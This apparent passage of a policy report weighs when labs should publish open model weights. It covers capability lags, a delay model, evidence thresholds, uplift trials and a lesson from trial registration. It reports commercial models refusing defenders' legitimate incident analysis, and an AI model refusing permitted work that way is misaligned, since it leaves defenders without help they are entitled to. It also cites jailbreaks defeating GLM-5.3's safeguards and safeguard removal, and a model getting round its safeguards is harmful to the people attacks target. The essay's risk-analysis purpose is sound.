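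CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) estimated a similar lag for hacking and a longer one for general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index from the research group Epoch AI to estimate the lag for the later GLM-5.3. In December, Raschka estimated, in days, how far two newer models lagged in general ability.

| Estimate | What it covers | Open model | Approximate lag |
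|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |

A lab whose model already trails the best open one gains almost no safety by withholding it. A leading lab can use the time before open models catch up to give defenders a head start. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected organisations. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in an Anthropic report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before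 attackers had similar models.

The lag between open and closed models is a poor basis for forecasts. AISI warned that its July figure did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and another closed model had made that spring. Tests also become too easy. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest test network AISI had built. A test that the leading models have beaten can't show how far ahead they are. Cloutier and colleagues argue that each benchmark suits only its own era, so a single set shouldn't be used to measure the gap over several years. A lab that ties its policy to the lag would have to say beforehand how it will replace a test that has become too easy. It would also need a separate estimate for biology, since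 AISI's covers only hacking.

### Whether small steps add up

Tse and colleagues point out that small marginal risks can compound over successive releases, even when each release looks acceptable on its own. The imaginary lab's rule has this weakness because it allows a model to score up to five points above the best one already available to download. Suppose that the best open model scores 40. The lab publishes one that scores 45, and a rival with the same rule publishes one that scores 50. After six such releases, the best open model scores 70, although every lab has followed the rule.

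A defender of marginal risk could reply that no single lab could have prevented this, because its rivals would have published anyway. If that is true, the reply is sound. But when every lab follows such a rule, each release makes the next one allowable, and a lab that counts only its own five points leaves out the later releases that its own makes possible. A single lab could even produce the same increase on its own by using its last model as the baseline for the next.

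Marginal risk shouldn't be the only test. The imaginary lab could leave its own models out of the baseline. It could also add a fixed limit, such as 15 points above the best open model on a named date. Above that limit, a small marginal risk would not be enough to justify publication, and the lab would have to review the total risk. The limit should not be a permanent ban, because once rivals have passed it, withholding another model of the same ability may protect nobody. OpenAI's framework similarly allows the company to relax its requirements after a rival's release only if the overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

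### How well safeguards hold

Safeguards can be useful even if a skilled attacker can remove them. Commey distinguishes sophisticated attackers, who will remove the safeguards, from opportunists, who may give up when a model refuses. A lab should therefore measure how much casual misuse the safeguards deter and, separately, how much legitimate work they obstruct.

Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3 bears mostly on the opportunists. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased malicious people's hacking ability, though defenders could benefit from the model too.

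Anthropic sells access to a closed competitor, which is a reason to be cautious about its verdict. CAISI had separately ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open model for hacking, which supports the finding about ability but not the one about safeguards. Z.ai had described several layers of protection, including systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Baptista and Chen reported in August that critics replied that such measures are harder to enforce once people can download and alter the model.

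Tests of safeguards tend to overstate how well they work. According to Tse and colleagues, a little further training can often restore knowledge that developers tried to remove from a model, and the usual evaluations can make such safeguards look more durable than they are.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more promising, because further training can't simply restore what the model never learned. Tse and colleagues count this among the most durable defences. They add that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, and that researchers don't yet know which training material produces which abilities.

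Filtering training data may do little to prevent hacking, which probably draws on the same programming skills that every lab wants its model to have. It may work better in biology, where more of the danger could lie in specialised knowledge. In either case the lab should publish the model's score after filtering, rather than only the reduction, because the release decision depends on how dangerous the model still is.

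### Recorded misuse and defensive use

Real incidents seem to be the most direct evidence, but they are hard to attribute. Booz Allen lists a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025, in which AI did almost all the work, and the intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The second provides little evidence about open weights because, as Commey recounts, OpenAI traced it mainly to an internal research model that it was testing with reduced safeguards.

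A lack of incidents is also hard to interpret. In September, Sanabria (2026) wrote in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that attackers were using AI to improve phishing messages, copy websites and carry out parts of attacks. But he had seen no increase in attacks through previously unknown flaws, and guessed that known flaws still worked well enough for attackers. That is some evidence that the extra danger had been small so far. However, a developer can see misuse on its own servers but not on downloaded copies, so the record probably undercounts misuse of open models.

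In October, a wave of critical flaws in widely used software came to light. Lambert (2026) discussed reports that the people who respond to such emergencies were under strain in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He thought this looked like the system working, and his best guess was that more people and resources were going into repairs. A rising count of disclosed flaws may therefore mean that defenders are doing well, and a lab that named "more vulnerabilities" as a reason to close its models might be reacting to improved defense.

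The best example of defensive use comes from the Hugging Face intrusion. According to Commey, the company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The staff then completed the analysis by running GLM-5.2 on their own machines, so they could process more than 17,000 recorded events without sending them to an outside model provider. Z.ai argues more broadly that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced tools.

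This is a good argument for giving defenders a model they can run themselves, but a weaker one for publishing the weights to everyone. Commey suggests that a vetted organisation could instead hold a private copy, or that a provider could offer emergency access to identified responders. Hugging Face also used a model that was already public, so its experience provides little evidence about what releasing a more capable model would add.

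A lab that wants to count defensive benefits should measure the time between defenders getting access to a model and having a working fix, since finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Figures for this are scarce. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that passes AI-discovered flaws to the people who can fix them. The White House said in the announcement that work had begun, but gave no repair times.

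### What the model costs to run

AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network would cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model was also less capable, and in the 20-machine network it did worse than a closed model seven months older. The estimates use advertised prices and cover only computing, not the labour of choosing a target, breaking in or, on the defenders' side, repairing the damage.

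Lower running costs make a model accessible to more people, both legitimate and malicious users. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, which puts it beyond a small hospital or a lone criminal using only their own equipment. The larger version of gpt-oss, however, runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model's size is only a temporary safeguard, because hosting companies can rent out access, others can train smaller copies, and computing may get cheaper while the weights remain available.

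### Commey's model of delay

Commey's model, first published in July 2026, combines several of these observations. It starts from the question in the paper's title because withholding an AI model delays only people who can't get one elsewhere.

While the lab keeps its model closed, each group finds a substitute at some rate, λ, per year. This rate covers every route, including theft, a rival's release and the group's own research, and the rates of independent routes add. If λ is constant, the group waits 1/λ years on average, and the chance that it still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt).

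If the lab publishes the model, everyone has it at once. Publication therefore adds q × e^(−λt) to a group's expected ability at time t, where q is the model's usefulness to that group. Commey's illustrative values give the following results after one year.

| | Sophisticated attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of finding a substitute, λ | 0.95 a year | 0.70 a year |
| Average wait | 1.05 years | 1.43 years |
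| Chance of still having none after a year | 39% | 50% |
| Usefulness, q | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| What publication adds, q × e^(−λt) | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Defenders gain slightly more here because they would have waited longer, but the result easily reverses. Suppose the model is equally useful to both groups (q = 1), but attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5. Publication then adds 0.82 for attackers and only 0.22 for defenders. Opportunistic attackers, who have almost no alternative, gain nearly the full q in either case.

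Commey also derives a threshold, because a gain in ability does not by itself determine whether welfare rises or falls. The derivation starts from a case in which sophisticated attackers could never find a substitute for the model, so publishing it would cause all the harm they can do with it. The net value of publishing's other effects is the benefit to users and defenders, minus the harm from casual misuse and the loss from being unable to recall the weights. Let θ be the share of the attackers' harm that remains after subtracting this net value. If θ is 0.7, the other effects offset 30% of the attackers' harm.

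In reality, attackers may find a substitute, and then they do some of the harm even if the lab withholds its model. In Commey's simplest version, that share is λ/(λ + ρ), where ρ is the rate at which the calculation discounts the future. Publishing is better when the share exceeds θ. Solving for λ gives the threshold:

λ* = ρθ/(1 − θ)

With ρ = 0.35, harm a year away counts about 30% less than harm today. If θ = 0.7, the threshold rate is 0.35 × 0.7/0.3, or about 0.82 a year, which means an average wait of 1.2 years. The lab should publish if it expects sophisticated attackers to find a substitute sooner than that on average, and otherwise keep the model closed.

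The answer is sensitive to θ. The corresponding wait is 1.9 years when θ is 0.6 and less than nine months when it is 0.8. In some cases there is no threshold. If the other effects of publishing are harmful on balance or cancel out, θ is at least 1 and withholding is better however fast attackers find substitutes. If their net benefit outweighs all the harm from sophisticated attackers, θ is below zero and publishing is always better.

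AISI's estimate of four to seven months is the time between the releases of models with similar scores, which may differ from the time an attacker waits. An attacker may need longer to put a downloaded model to use, or may steal one sooner. A new open model also reaches attackers and defenders on the same day, whereas Commey assumes that the two groups find substitutes independently. If the formula used AISI's estimate as the average wait despite these differences, the rate would be between 1.7 and 3 a year, well above 0.82.

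Commey then compares four policies in a more complicated version: keeping the model closed, giving selected defenders a head start before publication, publishing with safeguards, and publishing with almost none. A head start works only if defenders put protection in place before the weights come out and before attackers find a substitute. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios (2026). Tse and colleagues write that vetted security partners evaluated the model first. With Commey's illustrative rates, a typical defender would have about a 9% chance of being ready in time with a two-week head start, and about a 70% chance with a year.

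Commey ran the comparison for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs to see how much the result depends on the assumptions. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start in 31.3%, staying closed in 18.3%, and publishing with almost no safeguards in 6.8%. Commey chose the input ranges rather than estimating them from data, so these figures are not probabilities. Staying closed was best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones, where it was almost level with publishing with safeguards.

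Opportunistic misuse affected the results more than how fast attackers find substitutes. The share of cases that favoured staying closed rose from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the highest. For the speed of finding substitutes, the share fell from 25.3% in the slowest quarter to 12.9% in the fastest. A lab that argues only about what rivals or foreign governments already have may be neglecting the more important question of how many new people its release would enable.

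### What nobody has measured

The model is useful for showing which facts a lab would need, but it can't yet tell a lab what to do. Commey lists six quantities that remain unmeasured:

- how long sophisticated attackers need to get an adequate substitute by any route
- how long it takes different kinds of defenders to get one that they can legally use, and what it costs them
- how long defenders take to turn access into tested protection that is actually in use
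- how many attackers only a public release would enable, and how much harm they would do
- how much extra defensive work wider access produces, and whether attack or protection is cheaper to produce with the model
- how often providers' safeguards block legitimate defenders, how long an exception takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive evidence on their own systems

Some of these observations would be fairly easy to collect. Providers could count the defensive requests they refuse, and organisations with early access could record when they install each fix. The number of attackers whom a release would enable is much harder to estimate, although it may matter most.

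Commey also proposes four events that should reopen a release decision before the next generation of models: new foreign weights, a significant fall in running costs, evidence that people have removed the safeguards, and a failure to deploy promised protections. These are sensible reasons for a review, but a lab would need to make them more precise. Chinese labs published the weights of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro within about five months in 2026, so a lab that reopened its decision for every notable foreign model would be reviewing it almost constantly. People are so likely to remove the safeguards after an open release that the lab should assume this from the start. A failure to deploy protections is easier to use as a trigger, since the lab can set a deadline for each protection it promised.

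## Turning observations into a threshold

A lab that had measured everything on Commey's list would still have to decide how sure it needs to be before it publishes. That depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### How sure a lab has to be

Let b be the benefit of publishing a model's weights if the model turns out to be harmless, and h the loss if it turns out to be dangerous, both compared with keeping it closed. If the probability of danger is p, publishing brings an average gain of (1 − p) × b and an average loss of p × h. These are equal when

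p = b/(b + h)

Publishing is worthwhile only if the probability that the release is dangerous is below this break-even point. If a dangerous release would do 50 times as much harm as a harmless one would do good, then b = 1 and h = 50, and the break-even probability is 1/51, or about 2%.

Suppose the lab starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that its model is dangerous. The odds that the model is harmless are then 70 to 30, or 2.3 to 1, and the lab needs them to reach 50 to 1. It therefore needs evidence that favours safety by about 21 to 1, meaning a result 21 times more probable from a harmless model than from a dangerous one. Statisticians call this figure a likelihood ratio. In general the lab needs a ratio of (h/b) × p/(1 − p), which gives these values when b = 1:

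| Starting probability of danger | h = 10 | h = 50 | h = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 5.6 | 56 |
| 30% | 4.3 | 21 | 214 |
| 50% | 10 | 50 | 500 |

Two labs with identical test results could make opposite decisions and both be reasoning correctly. But a lab that never wrote down its h can lower it from 50 to 10 on the day it wants to publish without anyone outside noticing.

The benefit b covers only what is gained by publishing now instead of at the next review, since the lab can always publish later. The harm h excludes anything attackers could soon do anyway with a substitute. For a sense of scale, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, looked for threats with a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but real chance of causing more than $100 billion.

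No experiment can settle how much risk is acceptable for a given benefit. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) makes this argument about AI in general and treats the acceptable failure rate as a public decision that neither engineers nor self-certifying companies can make. Aviation set its one-in-a-billion standard through expert consensus, but no major jurisdiction had started a similar process for AI when the paper was written.

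### Evidence has to count in both directions

Suppose a test gives a bad result for 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, and the lab again starts with a 30% probability that its model is dangerous. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 are dangerous, and 240 of those test badly. The other 700 are safe, but 140 of them test badly. A bad result therefore raises the probability of danger to 240/380, or 63%, and a good result lowers it to 60/620, or 10%.

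Before running the test, the lab should expect a 38% chance of a bad result and a 62% chance of a good one. Weighted by those chances, the average of 63% and 10% is 30%, the same as the lab's estimate before the test. This principle, called conservation of expected evidence, holds for any test, so if a result would raise the lab's concern, its absence must lower it.

Seeing a warning sign and not seeing it can shift the probability of danger by very different amounts. Zuckerberg's plan to wait for harmful biological or chemical examples illustrates this. Suppose a dangerous model had a 5% chance of causing a visible attack within a year, and a safe one had no chance. An attack would show that the model was dangerous, but a year without one would lower the probability of danger only from 30% to 29%. The quiet year is therefore very weak evidence of safety, though a lab may cite it.

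A rule should specify which results would lead a lab to publish as well as which would make it stop. If the lab lists only the results that would make it stop, it can decide afterwards how reassuring it is not to have found them.

The trigger for opening should be stricter. A good result on the test above is only four times more probable from a safe model than from a dangerous one, well short of the 21 times needed to reach break-even. Good results on two independent tests would lower the probability of danger to 2.6%, still above break-even, and a third would lower it to 0.7%. Real tests are rarely independent, because a team that fails to bring out an ability in one test will probably fail in the next. Stopping takes much less evidence. If a lab publishes its models because it puts the probability of danger at 1%, a result only twice as probable from a dangerous model as from a safe one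 would raise that probability to the break-even point.

### When "no significant effect" is reassuring

The most direct way to find out whether a model helps attackers is to give it to some people but not others and compare how well they do on a harmless version of the task. Researchers often call the difference "uplift", although *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word because it implies an improvement that the evidence may not support.

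*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

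Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless, and the people judging the samples did not know who had used AI. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered beforehand, was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

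Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The researchers designed the trial to detect an improvement, and its failure to detect one doesn't show that there was none. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance (its power) of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success. The probability of a non-significant result was therefore at least 95% if AI made no difference and 64% if it doubled the odds, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 to 1. Someone who initially thought there was a 30% chance that AI doubled the odds should still put it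 at about 22% if all they know is that the result was not significant.

Other results from the same trial were more worrying. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, against 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, the researchers pooled the five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

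Hong and colleagues reported all of this and labelled the pooled analysis post hoc. But a lab defending a decision could accurately quote either "no significant difference" or "a significant improvement" from this trial, so it has to choose which outcome will count before it sees the results.

The lab also has to say beforehand how large an effect it would tolerate, which is called the equivalence margin. It can call the effect acceptably small only if the top of the confidence interval falls below that margin. The trial's main result would have passed with a margin of three, meaning that AI at most triples the success rate, but failed with a margin of two. Because nobody fixed a margin beforehand, readers can now pick whichever one gives the answer they prefer.

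*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends planning such studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and checking the result against limits fixed in advance. With 95% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, a finding of no effect is about 19 times as likely when there is no effect as when there is an effect of that size, which is close to the ratio the example lab needs.

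Studies that good would have to be large. By a standard approximation, ruling out a doubling of a 6.6% success rate takes about 770 people in each group, or ten times as many as took part in this trial. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a pilot study, predicts that most such studies will be too small to have adequate statistical power, and proposes combining the numbers with observations of how people worked. That may be realistic, but it gives a lab more room to interpret the result as it likes.

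A more sensitive outcome would help without adding that freedom. Suppose researchers counted the steps each person completed, and the standard deviation was about five. They could then rule out a gain of two steps with about 160 people in each group.

### What else the rule has to pin down

The models in the trial are now about a year and a half old, and Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst case even for its time. A test result applies only to the version of the model tested, the people who tested it, and the amount of effort they put in.

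METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for labs behind the leading ones. It leaves the thresholds blank for each lab to fill in and lists reference scores beside them. On BioLP-bench, a biology test, experts averaged 38.4%, OpenAI's o1 scored 33%, and its GPT-4o scored 20%. A lab that wrote "30%" would be promising to keep its models' scores below those of both the experts and o1.

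The template also records how testers obtained each score. The two models' BioLP-bench scores come from a single attempt at each question, while their scores on another biology test combine 32 attempts. A lab that did not specify the number of attempts in advance could change a model's score by changing that number. The o1 scores also come from a version with safeguards, so they are the wrong comparison for a model whose weights anyone can alter.

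METR suggests running the full set of tests at least every six months, and whenever a lab trains a model with four times the effective computing power of the last one tested. Testers should try as hard as an attacker who had the weights, which could mean fine-tuning the model, giving it tools and having several copies work together. An outside organisation would audit the lab every year. METR's template covers only when a lab must add protections or stop, so a lab would have to write its own rule for when to publish a model.

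The testers' effort limits how much a good result can prove. If they have a 5% chance of failing to bring out a dangerous ability, at least 5% of dangerous models will pass, however many questions the test contains. A safe model can then be at most 20 times as likely to pass as a dangerous one. The lab also can't easily show that its testers miss so few, because they would have to catch every one of about 60 models that it already knew to be dangerous.

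*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that tests give only a lower bound on ability. A lab can therefore set its threshold below the level that would worry it. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) calls this a buffer, and *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) likewise recommends a margin of safety. If the imaginary lab would worry about a ten-point lead over the best downloadable model, it could set its threshold at five points.

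An easy test can be very reassuring while models fail it, since a model that can't answer basic biology questions can't guide an amateur through making a weapon. To prepare for models passing it, Karnofsky suggests describing the hardest practical test in advance, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Tests that are easier to run can replace the hard test if failing them is strong evidence that the model would fail it too.

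Labs usually want high benchmark scores, but a lab that wants permission to publish has an incentive to get low ones. It could train a model to fail the specific test questions while leaving the underlying ability intact. Keeping some questions secret makes this harder. Testers should also be able to recover much of the suppressed ability by fine-tuning the model.

### What experts think of thresholds

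*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part.

| Statement, in shortened form | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds | 1.54 |
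| Thresholds are subject to Goodhart's law (a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure) | 1.20 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges | 0.62 |
| Studies of human uplift should guide capability thresholds | 0.61 |
| A model that exceeds a risk threshold should face a strict decision rule | 0.00 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The statement that scored zero was about thresholds for the probability and severity of harm, and the main reason for doubt was that nobody can estimate those reliably. That is a good objection to publishing weights whenever a calculated p falls below 2%. It is a weaker objection to a rule based on test scores, because the lab uses estimates of p, b and h to help choose the threshold but doesn't recalculate them for each release.

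The experts were divided on whether open models should have separate thresholds. Private-sector experts leaned against them (−0.42), and the others leaned in favour (0.52). The sample was small, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

Any threshold will also be somewhat arbitrary because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes, most risks vary continuously. A model with a lead of 4.9 points is hardly safer than one with a lead of 5.1. But if the lab is allowed to use its judgement near the threshold, outsiders can no longer check whether it followed the rule.

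### Whether a high bar favours doing nothing

Demanding strong evidence can be a way to avoid a decision. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more proof. They add that the existing evidence about AI is skewed, because companies choose what to disclose and fund much of the research, and because some harms are much easier to measure than others. A good record can also mislead. For example, the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth.

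A high bar for evidence favours whichever policy applies by default. Under the industry letter's standard of demonstrated harm, labs could keep publishing until somebody proved the danger. Casper and colleagues' criticism applies to that standard. The break-even calculation instead puts the burden of proof on those who want to publish, so the weights stay private unless there is evidence for releasing them. That suits an irreversible decision better, but it can be abused too, because a lab that wants to stay closed for commercial reasons can simply not run the tests.

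Casper and colleagues suggest a remedy that would work in both cases. Ignorance is a reason to require testing and reporting straight away, since those produce the missing evidence, even if it may also be a reason to postpone limits on developers. They propose 15 such measures, including model registration, independent risk assessments and incident reporting. A release rule can apply the same idea by requiring the lab to test its models on fixed dates, whether or not it wants to release them.

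Transformer, a publication on AI policy, also defends if-then commitments, the kind of promise that frontier safety frameworks contain, as evidence-based policy, because no restriction applies until a test finds a dangerous ability. People who think the danger is remote give up little by agreeing, and if the danger does appear, the response is already settled. The Carnegie Endowment essay considers a version for open models, under which a lab could not publish the weights of a model able to give a malicious amateur a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The essay does not settle whether this restriction would be worth the lost benefits.

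This answers the charge of inaction only if tests can find the ability in time, and the same essay concedes that probably no one will ever be able to rule the ability out completely. The wording of a threshold also matters. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines tripwires that people might have written in 2020, such as an AI showing what looks like deceptive behaviour, and observes that models have since crossed or nearly crossed them. A developer could easily dispute whether a given behaviour "looks like" deception.

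A lab may also fail to keep its commitment. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that competition led Anthropic to abandon several of its earlier safety commitments in February 2026, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky supported the change and now considers the strategy of specific commitments a mistake. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that one of the original goals was to make companies work urgently on protections, which didn't require ironclad commitments. This is a reasonable defence of flexible goals for protections that a lab still has to invent, but it is less convincing for open weights, where the lab only has to not publish them to keep its commitment.

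### A specimen rule

The rule below expands the imaginary lab's table so that an outsider could apply it. The numbers are still invented. "Lead" means how far the lab's model is ahead of the best model anyone can already download, after the testers have worked equally hard on both.

A model whose true lead in hacking was five points or more would pass that test at most 2.5% of the time, while a model with no lead would pass at least 95% of the time. If the testers never miss an ability, a model with no lead is therefore at least 38 times as likely to pass as one with a lead of five points or more. If they miss a dangerous ability 2% of the time, it is about 21 times as likely.

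1. This rule takes effect on 1 January 2027. It decides whether the lab publishes the weights of each new flagship model, and it applies to the exact version that the testers receive. If the lab trains the model further, testing starts again.
2. The lab reviews the decision every 1 March and 1 September, beginning in September 2027. It gives its newest flagship model to the testers five months before each review, whether or not it wants to publish.
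3. An outside organisation, which the lab names when it adopts the rule, carries out the tests. The lab pays in advance and cannot replace the testers while they are testing a model.
4. On the day testing starts, the testers choose the three most capable models that anyone can download. They exclude the lab's own models and any that others have built from them.
5. The testers remove the safeguards from all four models. They spend four weeks and the same computing budget on each, making it as good as they can at hacking and biology.
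6. For hacking, each model gets ten attempts at every task in a fixed set. The lab has never seen half of the tasks. The set is large enough for a model with no real lead to pass at least 95% of the time.
7. For biology, the testers run a randomized trial on harmless laboratory tasks. At least 160 novices use the lab's model and at least 160 use the best of the other three. The outcome is the number of steps that each person completes.
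8. The lab publishes the weights within 60 days of the review if the top of the 95% interval for the lead is below five points in hacking and below two steps in biology. The hacking score must also be no more than 15 points above that of the best model that anyone could download on 1 January 2027. If the model fails only this last condition, it stays closed until an outside panel has reviewed the total risk and recommended publication.
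9. If the best estimate of the lead is at least five points in hacking or two steps in biology, the model stays closed. The lab also publishes no smaller model derived from it until that smaller model has passed the same tests.
10. If the result meets neither clause 8 nor clause 9, the model stays closed until the next review. The testers may repeat the tests once and must combine both sets of results.
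11. If any of the four models solves more than 90% of the hacking tasks, the hacking result does not count. The testers then have 90 days to produce a harder set and repeat that test.
12. The testers publish the scores, the intervals and a description of their methods within 30 days of finishing, whatever the result. They leave out only details that would help an attacker.
13. The lab may amend the rule by publishing a dated notice with its reasons at least 90 days before the change takes effect. No amendment applies to a model already under test.
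14. A named auditor, independent of both the lab and the testers, compares each decision with the rule and publishes its findings within 60 days.

Suppose a model passes in biology and stays within the 15-point limit. If its estimated hacking lead is one point, with an interval from −2 to 4, the lab must publish it. If the lead is three points, with an interval from 0 to 6, the lab must keep the model closed but may test it once more. If the lead is six points, with an interval from 3 to 9, the lab also may not publish untested smaller versions.

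## What clinical trial registration achieved and where it failed

A rule that commits a lab to changing its release policy in response to pre-specified evidence does little unless somebody notices when the lab breaks it and the lab then faces consequences. Medicine has used a similar arrangement, trial registration, since 2000. Registration has made it much easier to catch researchers who change their main outcome, and it may have led them to report the results of large trials more honestly. But researchers still change a main outcome in roughly three out of ten registered trials, and they seldom disclose the change.

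### How a registry works

A 1997 law led to the American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. It now holds more than half a million entries, according to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026). A research team enters the trial's purpose, design and locations, who may take part, and which outcomes the trial will measure. The team names one or more primary outcomes, on which the main conclusion will rest, and usually some secondary ones.

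The registry dates each entry and keeps the earlier versions. A team can edit its entry after the trial has started, but anyone can see what the entry contained before the first patient joined. The entry may not have to include a plan for analysing the data, which is a weakness.

The law in the United States and many other places requires registration. Journals added a stronger incentive in 2005, when the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began requiring registration before the first patient enrols as a condition of publishing a trial in its members' journals. Under the CONSORT reporting guideline, which 585 journals endorse, authors should report every outcome they specified in advance, and disclose and explain any change they made after the trial began. A team with a good reason to change its outcome can therefore do so openly.

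### Switching before there were registries

Before registries existed, outsiders could rarely see a trial's plan. Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues obtained the protocols of trials approved in 1994 and 1995 from two Danish ethics committees, and found published articles for 102 of these trials. *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (2004) compares those articles with the protocols.

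Chan and colleagues reported that 82 of the 102 trials they studied had defined a primary outcome, and that 51 of those 82 (62%) had changed, added or dropped one. In 26 trials the article demoted a primary outcome named in the protocol, in 20 it left one out, and in 11 it presented a primary outcome that the protocol had never mentioned. None of the articles disclosed the change. When the team asked the researchers who ran the trials whether they had left any outcomes unreported, 42 of the 49 who answered said no, although all 42 had.

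The changes favoured significant outcomes in 16 trials and non-significant ones in 14, and in the other 21 the direction was mixed or unclear. This doesn't show that the researchers were trying to get significant results. Some protocols were vague about which outcome was primary. Some teams may have dropped an outcome because they could not measure it, and others may have wanted a non-significant result, for instance when checking a drug for side effects.

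The better evidence of bias comes from all the outcomes combined. For measures of benefit, the odds that an article reported an outcome in full were 2.4 times as high if the result was significant. For example, articles would show this ratio if they fully reported 71% of significant outcomes and 50% of the others. For measures of harm, the ratio was 4.7, though only 18 trials had enough data to be included. When asked why they had omitted a measure of benefit, researchers from 7 of 23 trials said the result had not been significant.

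If an AI lab makes an undisclosed change to its release plan, the change proves that the lab breached the plan but does not show why. Even with the full trial protocols, Chan and colleagues often could not tell why a team had changed its outcome measure.

### Switching after registration

*Comparison of registered and published primary outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (2009) covers 323 trials published in leading journals about three years after the editors' rule took effect. Only 147 were registered adequately, meaning before the trial ended and with a clear primary outcome. Of the rest, 89 were not registered, 48 were registered only after they ended, and 39 were registered without a clear primary outcome.

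Of the 147 adequately registered trials, 46 (31%) reported something different from what they had registered. The researchers could judge the effect of the change in 23 of these, and in 19 it favoured a significant result. If the direction had been decided by coin toss, 19 or more of the 23 would favour significance about once in 770 tries. This is much stronger evidence of bias than the 16 to 14 split in Denmark. However, the effect of the other 23 changes is unknown, and not every change was the trial team's idea, because reviewers and editors sometimes ask for outcomes that were not in the plan.

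The fall from 62% to 31% also does not show that registration halved the problem. Chan and colleagues had full protocols, whereas a registry entry is a short summary, so comparing a paper with its registry entry will miss some changes.

The share of trials with a changed primary outcome has stayed close to 31% since. Jones, Keil and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, reviewed 27 earlier studies and found a median of 31%. A later study, *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, found changes in 33% of 389 trials. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found them in 27% of 285 trials in journals on digestive and liver disease.

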